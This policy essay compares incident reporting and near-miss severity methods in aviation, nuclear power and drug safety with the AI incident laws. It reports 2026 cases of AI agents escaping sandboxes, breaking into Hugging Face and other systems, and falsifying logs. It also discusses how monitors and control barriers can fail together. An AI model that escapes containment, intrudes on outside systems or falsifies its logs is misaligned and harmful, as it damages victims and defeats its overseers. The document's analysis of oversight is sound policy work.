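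Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They forward reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, in both cases including the reporter's name and notifying the FAA. For any other report, an analyst may phone the reporter for details. NASA then date-stamps the identification strip, the part of the form with the reporter's name and contact details, and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, keeping no copy of it.

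Analysts also delete the names of other people, companies and aircraft from the text, and NASA destroys the original report. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it. However, once the strip has gone back, nobody can ask the reporter a follow-up question or trace the aircraft.

#### What the alerts can cause

When a report describes a fixable hazard, ASRS sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. Urgent hazards go out as Alert Bulletins, and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices. NASA raises some of these hazards again in a monthly teleconference with the FAA. ASRS had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 280 reports, and NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at over 8,150.

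The NASA briefing gives three examples from 2023. After an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, a representative promised to enlarge a painted X that marks closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. An FAA office found that two of its charts gave different turn directions for the same holding pattern, and said it should have them corrected by October. At Charlotte, the airport concluded that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions. The chart correction is a triggered action in the strict sense, because a regulator made it in response to a report.

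ASRS cannot order anyone to do anything, and recipients of its alerts often don't respond. NASA (2016) counted 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015 and 939 responses (42%), 325 of them from the FAA. A response may just explain why nothing needs to change, so the share of alerts that led to a correction must be lower than 42%.

The reports also have slower effects. NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. NASA is describing its own programme, though, and a rule with several sources is hard to credit to any one of them.

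Reynard thought people also reported because they wanted flying to be safer, and that most would stop if they saw no results. So NASA returns each reporter's strip with a thank-you letter and its newsletter.

### Protection inside the airline

ASRS can alert the FAA to a problem, but it can't retrain the pilot involved. The Aviation Safety Action Program, which airlines and repair stations can join, was set up to do this. Employees report to a committee of a company manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector. The committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what the employee must do, such as take extra training. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides.

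Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the agency takes no action against an employee whose report the programme's committee accepts. The committee excludes reports involving reckless or intentional violations, criminal activity, drug or alcohol abuse, or deliberate falsification. An employee who fails to complete the corrective action loses the protection. The company can reject changes the committee recommends to its procedures, but the programme's database must record why.

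The programme also uses the fear that a colleague will report first, so two pilots who made a mistake together each have a reason to file. If a report implicates another employee who hasn't filed one, the committee can invite that person to report. Someone who accepts in time gets the same consideration as the original reporter. If a person covered by the programme declines, the committee refers the possible violation to the FAA for investigation.

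The FAA's voluntary disclosure policy is the counterpart for companies. The agency forgoes enforcement when a company finds and discloses its own violation and promptly fixes the cause so that the violation doesn't recur.

The EU combines compulsory reporting with similar protection. Regulation 376/2014 defines a "just culture" as one that does not punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions that match their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, or for what a colleague reports about them. Member states must also not bring proceedings over unintentional infringements they know about only through a compulsory or voluntary report, though national criminal law still applies.

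Staff lose the protection for wilful misconduct, or for both a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility. Each member state must designate a body to which employees can complain if an employer breaks these rules. Employers must also write internal just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

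Doctors risk little by reporting a suspected drug reaction, yet most reactions go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the number of reactions that researchers found by intensive methods, such as monitoring patients or reviewing records, with the number that reached the ordinary reporting system. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

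Under-reporting of serious reactions was somewhat lower in general practice, with a median of 80%, but it was still about 95% in hospitals. The studies used very different methods, and deciding whether a drug caused a symptom involves judgement, so the 94% is a rough figure, but it is still far too high for fear of punishment to explain. *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (López-González and colleagues, 2009) found that the reason studies mentioned most often was a belief that only severe reactions need reporting. Protection from punishment weakens one reason not to report, but it doesn't give a busy doctor more time or persuade them that a report is useful.

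Drug safety monitoring can work with a low reporting rate because the same reaction happens to many people. If each case has a 6% chance of reaching the regulator, and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 reaches the regulator is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. For an event that happens only once, the chance is 6%.

### Inspectors and independent witnesses

The NRC stations its own staff, called resident inspectors, at operating plants. Under the NRC procedure *Follow-up of Events and Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2025), they respond to an event by forming an independent view of the plant's condition. They read the control-room instruments, plant logs and computer data, watch how the operators perform, and pass details to the analysts who estimate how close the plant came to core damage. They also check whether the plant classified the event correctly and notified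 the NRC and the state in time. Under the procedure, plants are expected to let inspectors enter the control room unannounced.

Inspectors then check every licensee event report for accuracy and completeness, normally within a year of receiving it. A separate part of the procedure covers reports that a plant may have failed to file. It also has inspectors look, when appropriate, at why a plant withdrew a notification. As a result, p is close to one for an event as visible as a reactor trip, but lower for a design error in old calculations, which an inspector might not find for years.

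The NRC once considered adding a voluntary reporting system modelled on ASRS to learn about human error, which is easier to understand from staff accounts than from instrument readings. The Aerospace Corporation studied the idea for the agency over six months and judged ASRS successful, fairly cheap and generally acceptable to the aviation community.

Doctors and patients provide an outside check on drug manufacturers because they can report directly to the FDA. Most reports arrive through manufacturers, but a company that discards a complaint cannot know whether the patient or doctor has also sent it to the agency. With a widely used drug, the company would have to assume that someone had reported the problem.

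### Protections in the AI laws

SB 53 keeps developers' reports out of public records, but it doesn't give them use immunity. Its reporting section doesn't stop California's attorney general from using a report in a case against the company that filed it. Officials who share a report with another agency must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The summaries that large developers submit about catastrophic risk from their internal use of models are also confidential, and only officials with a specific need to know can see them.

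The whistleblower clauses protect employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent or punish their disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

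These clauses protect an employee from the employer, whereas ASRS protects a person who made a mistake from the regulator. The clauses also have a high threshold. An engineer who saw an agent leave its sandbox without doing damage would have to judge whether that amounted to a substantial danger of catastrophe. An engineer outside the safety teams would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

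No frontier AI law now in force appears to offer a safe harbour, which is a promise of a reduced penalty or none for companies that report promptly. The EU AI Act comes closest. When national authorities set fines, including those for high-risk systems, they must consider whether the company itself reported the infringement, but the Act doesn't promise a lower fine in return. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

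The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, has also proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, through which companies would share failures, mainly security ones. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by a pilot and former UN official who once filed an ASRS report, notes that the design has no equivalent of NASA. Participating organisations would run the exchange, with governments as "non-controlling observers".

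### Who revealed the incidents of 2026

California has no resident inspectors for AI. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from both developers and the public. The office must review the developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. At the August hearing on the Hugging Face break-in, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law, according to Mission Local. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits of the leading companies' safety practices, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

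The table shows how several incidents became public. A reader's comment on the CircleID article is the source for the Alibaba entry, and it is a weak one.

| Incident | Who first made it public | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | The victim | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI identified its own models five days later |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website in May | The press | Reuters linked the incident to OpenAI in September |
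| Anthropic and Meta models enter outside organisations' systems | The developers | Both companies published after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | The developer | Anthropic disclosed it in October |
| Alibaba's ROME agent escapes during training | The developer, in a research paper | A cloud firewall caught it, and the team at first assumed an ordinary security incident |

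GovAI reports that the public has also learned of recent incidents from independent researchers and government evaluators. It found that none of these incidents became public because of a mandatory report. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because mandatory reports are usually confidential and one could exist without the public knowing. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. But in California, officials decided that the law did not cover the event, and the public learned of it from the victim.

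An outside victim is the closest thing AI has to an air traffic controller watching radar, but the comparison has two limits. First, Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken in but not whose agents were responsible, whereas an airliner normally transmits its identity. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Second, an agent that misbehaves only inside its developer's own systems has no outside victim, so p depends almost entirely on the company unless an employee speaks up.

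OpenAI let outsiders investigate the break-in, on terms it helped to set. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they agreed at OpenAI's request not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised the report but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

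Despite the restrictions, the investigators found the falsified logs that now bear on whether SB 53 applied. But those findings concern the agents, and a regulator deciding on a penalty or a required fix would need answers to the excluded questions about the company's conduct. An NRC inspector examining an event answers to the agency, and the plant doesn't choose the dates or the questions.

### Would immunity protect negligence?

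The reader who described the Alibaba escape in a comment on the CircleID article also argued that lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the immunity that pilots have, especially after the summer's containment failures. A company could cut corners, report the resulting accident and avoid the penalty. In 1979 Bond similarly complained that the ASRS waiver was getting in the way of enforcement. The worry is more serious with companies, because a pilot who takes a risk shares the danger, while a developer that skips a safeguard may gain months on its competitors and leave others with the damage.

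Defenders of a safe harbour can reply that the aviation version already excludes most of what the objector fears. It doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a recorded violation removes the waiver for five years. Similar terms for AI would probably not protect OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which harmed another company, but could cover an escape that the developer caught before it reached anyone. A developer with several incidents a year would soon use up its waiver. Legislators could also adopt only the part that Reynard thought essential, which would bar the state from using a report as evidence against the company but still let it punish the company on evidence gathered independently.

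That reply addresses negligence better than it addresses failure to report. The same reader pointed out that aviation authorities can often see a violation without a report, and that an AI oversight body relying on volunteers would not have that leverage. A developer that stays silent about an incident that never leaves its own systems may face no penalty, so the offer of a reduced one would not encourage it to report. GovAI's brief combines its safe harbour with measures that would make staying silent riskier, including independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and rules on what data developers must preserve.

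## Measuring how serious a single event was

Officials who receive a report have to decide how much attention the event deserves. If people died, they can start from the death toll. A near miss has no death toll, and the plant or aircraft may be back in normal service before anyone reads the report. Nuclear and aviation regulators have methods for measuring numerically how serious a near miss was, and the nuclear method is the most developed.

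In September 1994, while the reactor at the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas was in cold shutdown, operators broke the rules by carrying out two operations at the same time. They diagnosed the problem immediately and closed a valve, but about 9,200 gallons of the reactor's cooling water had already drained into a storage tank. The remaining water warmed by 7°F. The NRC still calculated a probability of 3 in 1,000 that such an event would end in core damage, three times the level at which it now reports an event to Congress.

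### The Accident Sequence Precursor Program

The figure for Wolf Creek comes from the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program, which looks for precursors, events calculated to have brought a plant measurably closer to core damage. Its method goes back to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a reactor accident by combining the failure probabilities of many parts. In 1978 a committee that reviewed the study told the NRC to make more use of operating data and to analyse possible precursors the same way. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 concluded that the NRC and the industry must both evaluate operating experience systematically, and the agency set up the programme in response.

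The analysis starts with licensee event reports (LERs). The Idaho National Laboratory, under contract, reads the LERs from power reactors, except those about security. It keeps a report for further study if the reactor tripped and something else went wrong, if the plant lost outside power or cooling water, or if part of an important safety system could not work. It also keeps any event that the licensee rates above a set risk, and any that an experienced reader thinks could have led to core damage. This screening removes about 85% of LERs.

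An NRC analyst then reviews each remaining report, and a simple calculation using pessimistic assumptions is often enough to settle it. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in January 2023, a torn diaphragm left an emergency cooling system out of action for about 25 hours. The analyst assumed the system was useless for the whole period and still calculated an increase in risk of only 2 in 100 million, a fiftieth of the programme's threshold.

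The NRC runs the events that remain after this review through its Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, one for each plant. Each model consists mainly of event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree uses the failure probabilities of a system's parts to calculate how likely the system is to fail. To study a real event, the analyst marks as failed whatever failed that day and leaves everything else at its usual failure probability. The model then calculates the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed.

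Analysts first run the calculation as if the crew could do nothing to recover, then consider which repairs or workarounds were realistic. A second analyst and a branch chief check the work. If the event qualifies as a precursor, the plant has 30 days to comment before the NRC makes the analysis public.

When something disturbs the plant, such as a reactor trip, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the chance of core damage given what happened. If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the plant, the analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the period when the equipment could not have worked. If there was both a disturbance and broken equipment, the programme uses the higher figure.

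An event normally counts as a precursor if its result is at least one in a million. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page lists the bands alongside the colours that inspectors give their findings. A finding's colour affects how much extra inspection a plant receives.

| CCDP or ΔCDP | Precursor category | Inspection colour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | None | Green |
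| 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | White |
| 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | Precursor | Yellow |
| 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | Important precursor | Red |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor | Red |

At some plants, a reactor trip must meet a higher threshold to count as a precursor, because every trip carries some risk and the programme would otherwise fill up with routine ones. The analyst compares the event with a standard bad trip at the same plant, in which the crew loses the normal means of removing heat and cannot restore it. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, tripped the reactor and cut outside power to half of its safety equipment. The fire was not a precursor, because its CCDP was 6 in a million, compared with 18 in a million for Waterford's standard bad trip.

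The ASP Program is one of three that use the same plant models. In another, analysts make a rough estimate within several days of an event to help the NRC decide whether to send extra inspectors. The third rates individual failings by the plant's operator. The ASP analysis covers all equipment that was broken or out for planned maintenance at the time, whoever was to blame. It takes longer, so it will seldom be the first to trigger action, but it shows whether the quicker judgements missed a dangerous combination of problems.

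### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a plant loses outside power and that three things then have to go wrong before the core is damaged:

- the backup generator fails (probability 0.02);
- the last cooling pump, which runs without electricity, fails (0.05);
- nobody restores power in time (0.1).

If the plant has two generators and one was already out of service, the CCDP is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. That makes the event an important precursor, even if the other generator started normally.

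If both generators were available, both would have to fail for core damage to occur. Assuming they fail independently, the probability is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million. The two plants had the same power cut and the same harmless outcome, but core damage was 50 times more likely at the first.

Suppose instead that there was no power cut, but a test reveals that one generator would not have worked for the past 30 days. If the plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year on average, the chance of a power cut in those 30 days was about 0.0025. Multiplying that by the difference between the two results above gives a ΔCDP of about 0.00000024, well below the one-in-a-million threshold for a precursor. The generator would have to be broken for about four months to reach that threshold, which could happen without anyone noticing because it runs only in tests and emergencies.

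### Results for 2023 and 2024

Hunter (2024), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report*, and Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, give these counts:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| LERs | 138 | 165 |
| Screened out at the start | 119 | 141 |
| Analysed further | 19 | 24 |
| Precursors with an LER | 1 | 9 |
| Precursors without an LER | 4 | 1 |
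| All precursors | 5 | 10 |

One of the five precursors for 2023 happened in late 2022, and the programme counts it under that year when it calculates trends.

Five of the 15 precursors had no LER, and all five came from backup generator failures. Because a single failed component with a working duplicate is exempt from reporting, some failures go unreported even though their calculated risk is above one in a million. The NRC learned of these five in other ways and treated them as inspection findings. A reporting rule with exemptions therefore needs a second source of information.

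Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began, and finds no significant trend in their rate. A year earlier, the same test found a significant decline across the 80 precursors from 2014 to 2023. Moving the window by one year removed the decline, so neither result is strong evidence of whether plants are getting safer. The reports treat the absence of a rising trend as a sign that NRC oversight is effective, which is a generous reading of so few events.

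The count also doesn't show that two of the 74 precursors, both involving a loss of outside power, account for about 65% of the total calculated risk. Backup generator failures have become more common among precursors, with 16 in the three years to 2024, matching the previous peak in 1990–1992.

Significant precursors are rare. The most recent one on the NRC's list, which is complete to mid-2024, was in 2002, when inspections at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that the lid of the reactor vessel had degraded around leaking nozzles. The agency put the probability of core damage from that event at 6 in 1,000. The NRC's annual *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* includes significant precursors, and the edition for the 2025 fiscal year lists no event at a commercial power plant.

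### After the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The programme was still running in mid-2026. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out on 16 June, the day after an agency-wide reorganisation took effect. The NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* page still lists the same branch as responsible for the work. The office keeps its agency-wide role, though the NRC has said it will rank research by how much it contributes to critical licensing and oversight projects.

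The changes to inspection may matter more to the programme than the reorganisation does. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes a cut of about 38% in the resources for safety inspections at operating plants. The NRC reviewed precursors, among other evidence, before approving the cut. Inspection findings supplied 51% of precursors in the decade to 2024, including all five in 2023 and eight of the ten in 2024. If inspectors look at less, they may find fewer precursors, and the lower count could seem to justify the cut.

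The effect may be limited, because the NRC still plans to station at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, and plants' own tests will continue to reveal most broken generators. It is more likely to show in subtler faults, such as a design error or a poor maintenance procedure that no test covers. The Commission asked for a review of the new engineering inspections after 24 months.

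### Aviation: expected deaths and remaining barriers

The ASP Program calculates how close a single past event came to disaster. The FAA mostly needs a forecast, because when reports suggest that an airliner's design has a fault, its engineers have to judge whether to order a repair, and how soon. They use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which the FAA published in 2011.

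For a fault that occurs at a steady rate, the central formula is, in simplified form:

expected deaths = N × U × T × F × C × S

N is the number of aircraft affected, U the hours each flies in a year, and T the years they will remain in service. F is the frequency of the fault per flight hour, C the probability that the fault leads to an accident, and S the number of people such an accident would kill. For parts that wear out, engineers replace the constant fault rate with a forecast based on the parts' age, and account for the chance that an inspection finds the damage first.

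In another invented case, a fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 20 more years, will fly 24 million hours. If the fault occurs once per million hours and one occurrence in a hundred ends in an accident, the expected number of accidents is 0.24. If each accident would kill 120 of the 150 people on board, the expected number of deaths is about 29.

The method also calculates the risk to one person on one flight, because a small fleet with a dangerous fault could have a low total of expected deaths. Here that risk is 8 in a billion per flight hour, well below the FAA's guideline of about one in ten million. An engineer who looked only at this figure would leave the fault alone, but the total of 29 expected deaths is hard to ignore. Engineers can also rerun the formula with a proposed repair schedule, which helps them set the deadline in an airworthiness directive.

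C is usually the hardest number to estimate. A few early reports may show how often a sensor fails, but they provide little evidence of how often a startled crew will respond wrongly. The FAA applied the method to the Boeing 737 MAX between its two fatal crashes and let the aircraft keep flying. In 2022 a US National Academies committee reviewed the method at Congress's request and recommended, among other things, that the FAA treat human performance and uncertainty more rigorously.

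European aviation authorities grade individual occurrences, as the NRC does, but mostly without calculating a probability. Since January 2023, a 2020 regulation has required national authorities to use the European Risk Classification Scheme. An official first assigns a letter based on what kind of accident the occurrence could have become and how many people it could have killed. The official then records which barriers on a standard list failed and which remained to prevent the accident. The barriers include aircraft design, procedures, the crew's awareness, warning systems and last-moment recovery. Fixed weights convert these answers into a score, and the letter and score together give the occurrence a position on a coloured grid.

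Two airliners that pass too close because of a controller's mistake would thus get a worse rating if the pilots saw each other only by luck than if an on-board alarm had told one to climb and the other to descend. The weights come from expert judgement, so the scheme is cruder than a plant model. But an official can rate an occurrence from an ordinary report, and authorities in different countries can compare their ratings. That suits a system that receives hundreds of thousands of reports a year.

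### How far to trust the numbers

One objection to calculations like the NRC's is that a model includes only the accidents its builders thought of. The committee that recommended precursor analysis in 1978 also judged that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The NRC added earthquakes to all its models only in 2017 and high winds in 2020, and most still leave out fires and floods inside the plant. When a pump broke at the Farley plant in Alabama in 2023, the first risk estimate was around half the precursor threshold. Hunter warned that including fires, which Farley's model left out, could raise the estimate above the threshold. Inspectors later rated the event Green.

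Operators' actions are harder to model than pump failures. At Wolf Creek, a quick diagnosis ended the event, and an analyst has to estimate the probability that a crew would have been slower. At Three Mile Island, the operators misread what was happening and made matters worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water. Models handle an operator's failure to act in time fairly well, but they handle an operator who confidently does the wrong thing much less well, because there are so many possible wrong actions.

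The multiplication in the worked example also assumes that the generators fail independently. But they may share a fuel supply or a maintenance crew, or the same flood could hit both. If 5% of generator failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, and the CCDP more than triples, from 2 in a million to nearly 7 in a million. One tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

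NRC analysts have partial answers to all of these objections. Plant models include common-cause failures. Analysts are expected to vary doubtful assumptions and report how much the result changes, and to use the plant's own studies to assess hazards missing from the model. Each band spans a factor of ten, so moderate errors often leave an event in the same band. Perhaps the best defence is that the numbers are mainly useful for ranking events. If a model overstates the value of a pump in every event, the order of events at that plant may still be right.

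Operating experience cannot show whether the absolute figures are right. The calculated probabilities of core damage for the seven significant precursors from June 1985 to 2002 total 0.031. None of the seven led to core damage, as one would expect if the figures are correct. But if the true probabilities were ten times higher, the chance of seeing no core damage would still be nearly three in four. So the NRC has good grounds for ranking events by seriousness, but weaker grounds for saying that an event's chance of core damage was 3 in 1,000 rather than 3 in 100.

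### Severity scales for AI incidents

Most published scales for AI incidents grade the harm that has already happened. The OECD distinguishes between AI incidents, serious AI incidents and AI disasters. It defines a disaster as an incident that disrupts a community or a society and may overwhelm its ability to cope. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to score the severity of several kinds of harm in publicly reported incidents. These scales are useful for comparing different events, such as a wrongful arrest and a fatal crash.

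Severity scales based on harm are of little use for near misses. An agent that escapes its sandbox and harms nobody gets the lowest score, whether a second barrier stopped it immediately or it moved around the company's network for a week. The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, but the term covers both cases without ranking them. The US federal guidance of October 2026 likewise defines a control near miss but gives no method for grading one.

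The International Nuclear Event Scale, which the International Atomic Energy Agency runs with the OECD's nuclear agency, shows that one public scale can cover both actual harm and near misses. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. The upper levels depend on radiation released or damage done, but an event with no release can reach level 3 if it left a plant with almost no safety provisions to prevent an accident. No AI scale in general use appears to have a comparable rule.

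### Estimating how close an AI incident came

The deception category in the state AI laws has a test of "materially increased catastrophic risk", which comes close to requiring a precursor calculation. For a reactor, ΔCDP measures the increase in the probability of catastrophe. The NRC gives its analysts a model of every plant, a threshold and weeks or months to do the work, but the state laws give developers neither a model nor a threshold.

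The arithmetic would be easy to copy for AI. In an invented example, an agent has just left its sandbox. Monitoring misses it for long enough to matter with probability 0.2, it breaks into an outside company with probability 0.3, the access it gains reaches a critical service such as a power grid with probability 0.01, and nobody stops it in time with probability 0.1. Multiplying these gives 6 in 100,000, which would be a Yellow event for a reactor.

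But nobody knows whether the third figure is 0.01. If it could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1, the result could fall anywhere from below the precursor threshold to well into the band for important precursors. No published analysis of the Hugging Face break-in appears to estimate the probability of a catastrophic outcome, and an honest estimate would probably have a range at least that wide.

A usable estimate would first need an agreed end point. Nuclear analysts picked core damage, a definite physical state that comes before most of the harm to the public. AI has several possible catastrophes with little in common, and an estimate for a cyberattack wouldn't apply to a biological weapon. The estimate would also need a standard map of the barriers at each developer, from the sandbox to the people who can shut a model down, and a record of how often each barrier has been tested and how often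 it failed. Nuclear plants run their backup generators on a schedule and log the results. AI companies know how many agent runs they have monitored and how many alarms they missed and later found, but they don't normally publish either number.

Common-cause failures would dominate the calculation, because a weakness in one copy of a model is a weakness in all of them. If a developer uses a similar model as the monitor, the agent and the monitor might fail together. An agent pursuing a goal can also look for whichever barrier is weakest at the time, whereas a generator fails regardless of whether the pump is working. A failure rate measured against one model may not hold for a more capable successor, and developers replace their models within months, while a reactor's design changes little in decades.

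Some of the methods needed to measure how serious an AI incident was already exist. Safety researchers run "control evaluations", in which a model deliberately attempts sabotage and a monitoring system tries to catch it. These tests measure how often that one barrier fails. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes how assessors can trace paths from an AI system's abilities to harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. The method is meant for judging a system in advance, but an investigator could start from the same paths after an incident.

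Unlike nuclear engineers, AI investigators can also rerun an event, provided the developer has kept the model, its instructions and the logs and lets an outsider use them. An investigator could rebuild the Hugging Face scenario in a simulation, replace the target with a mock hospital or power company, and count how many of a thousand runs end in serious damage. That would directly estimate the conditional probability, at least for the part of the path that the simulation covers. The method would fail if the model detected the simulation and behaved differently.

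Until then, the European aviation scheme is a more realistic model for AI than the NRC's. An official with a decent incident report could record the worst credible outcome, which safeguards failed, which held, and whether the event stopped because of a safeguard or because the agent had no reason to go further. In the Hugging Face case, the sandbox failed and the victim's own security team stopped the attack. An official could record both facts without estimating a probability, but the brief statement that SB 53 requires could leave them out.

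## Finding a pattern in many weak reports

When a nuclear plant reports a broken generator, engineers can calculate how much the failure raised the risk of disaster, because they know what each part does. A drug safety reviewer who reads that a woman had a stroke a week after starting a new medicine can't tell from that report alone whether the medicine caused it. People have strokes every day, and some of them will have started a medicine the week before. The reviewer needs to know whether strokes follow this medicine more often than chance would produce.

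Drug regulators therefore look for patterns across large numbers of reports. The number they need depends mainly on how common the harm is among people who never took the product.

### What a single report can show

In its best-practice guide for staff, FDA (2024) asks reviewers to weigh five things when judging whether a product caused the event in one report: the timing, whether similar products cause the same harm, whether a biological mechanism is plausible, the quality of the information, and other possible causes such as a second illness or drug. Nobody has validated a standard way to combine these into a verdict. Reviewers have often rated the link "probable", "possible" or "unlikely".

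Sometimes one report is nearly enough to show that a drug caused a symptom. If the symptom stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient restarts it, the drug is the likely cause. A well-documented case of a very rare disease can also be strong evidence. The FDA gives the example of psoriasis patients on the drug efalizumab who developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a brain infection that hardly ever occurs in people with healthy immune systems. The maker withdrew the drug in 2009 after a handful of cases.

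But most harms that drugs cause, such as heart attacks and liver damage, also have many other causes. To detect these harms, FDA staff both read reports and search them statistically. For the first three years after a drug is approved, they read new reports on it every week. After that, they generally read only new reports of events of special interest, and run a statistical search of all the drug's reports at least once a year.

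### The proportional reporting ratio

The FDA often doesn't know how many people have taken a drug, so it can't divide the number of harms by the number of patients. It can instead use the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular harm, divided by the share of all other drugs' reports that mention it.

In an invented example, a drug has 2,000 reports, and 12 of them mention liver failure. All other drugs together have 1,000,000 reports, and 300 mention liver failure.

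| | Reports of liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 12 | 2,000 | 0.006 |
| All other drugs | 300 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003 |

The ratio is 0.006 / 0.0003 = 20. If liver failure made up the same share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports, analysts would expect 0.6 reports instead of 12. This example easily meets a common rule of thumb, which flags a drug and a harm when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

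A ratio of 20 means that liver failure is 20 times as common among reports about this drug as among reports about other drugs, not that the drug makes liver failure 20 times more likely.

### Shrinking the ratio when counts are small

The ratio is unreliable when there are few reports. If analysts expect 0.05 reports of some harm and receive one, the ratio is also 20, but one report could easily be a coincidence. A large database contains so many combinations of drug and harm that thousands of them will have high ratios by chance.

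The FDA has long dealt with this using a method called the multi-item gamma Poisson shrinker. It first assumes that a given drug-harm pair is probably much like the others in the database, most of which have ratios near 1. Reports on the pair then move the estimate away from that starting point, and more reports move it further. Mathematically, the method treats the observed count as a Poisson variable whose mean is the expected count multiplied by an unknown true ratio. It then uses a mixture of two gamma distributions to estimate how these ratios vary across the database.

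For example, in a simplified version with a single gamma distribution whose parameters are both 1, the estimate is (observed + 1) / (expected + 1), as if each pair had one more observed report and one more expected report.

| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio | Low end of the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 20 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| 120 | 6 | 20 | 17.3 | 14.8 |

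Analysts often flag a pair only if the low end of the range is at least 2. That rule would exclude the single report here and keep the other two rows.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but slows the response to real problems, because a new harm produces few reports at first. FDA staff may therefore use a lower threshold for serious harms and for products with a short safety record. The agency also tells them that an ordinary ratio doesn't rule out a problem.

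### What distorts the ratios

A ratio depends on people's decisions to report as well as on the drug. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* lists the main problems with such databases, including under-reporting, publicity, duplicate reports, missing clinical details and a lack of figures for how many people used each drug.

Under-reporting cancels out if it affects all drugs and harms equally, but publicity increases reporting of some more than others. Suppose a television programme links the invented drug to liver failure, and doctors send in 48 old cases that they hadn't thought worth reporting. The drug now has 60 reports of liver failure out of 2,048, and the ratio jumps from 20 to about 98, although no more patients are ill. Publicity can also hide a problem. If the programme had instead prompted 4,000 reports of a harmless rash, the 12 liver reports would be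 a smaller share of the drug's total, and the ratio would fall to under 7.

Patients' existing illnesses also distort the reports. Diabetes damages the kidneys, so kidney failure will appear often in reports about diabetes drugs even if the drugs are harmless.

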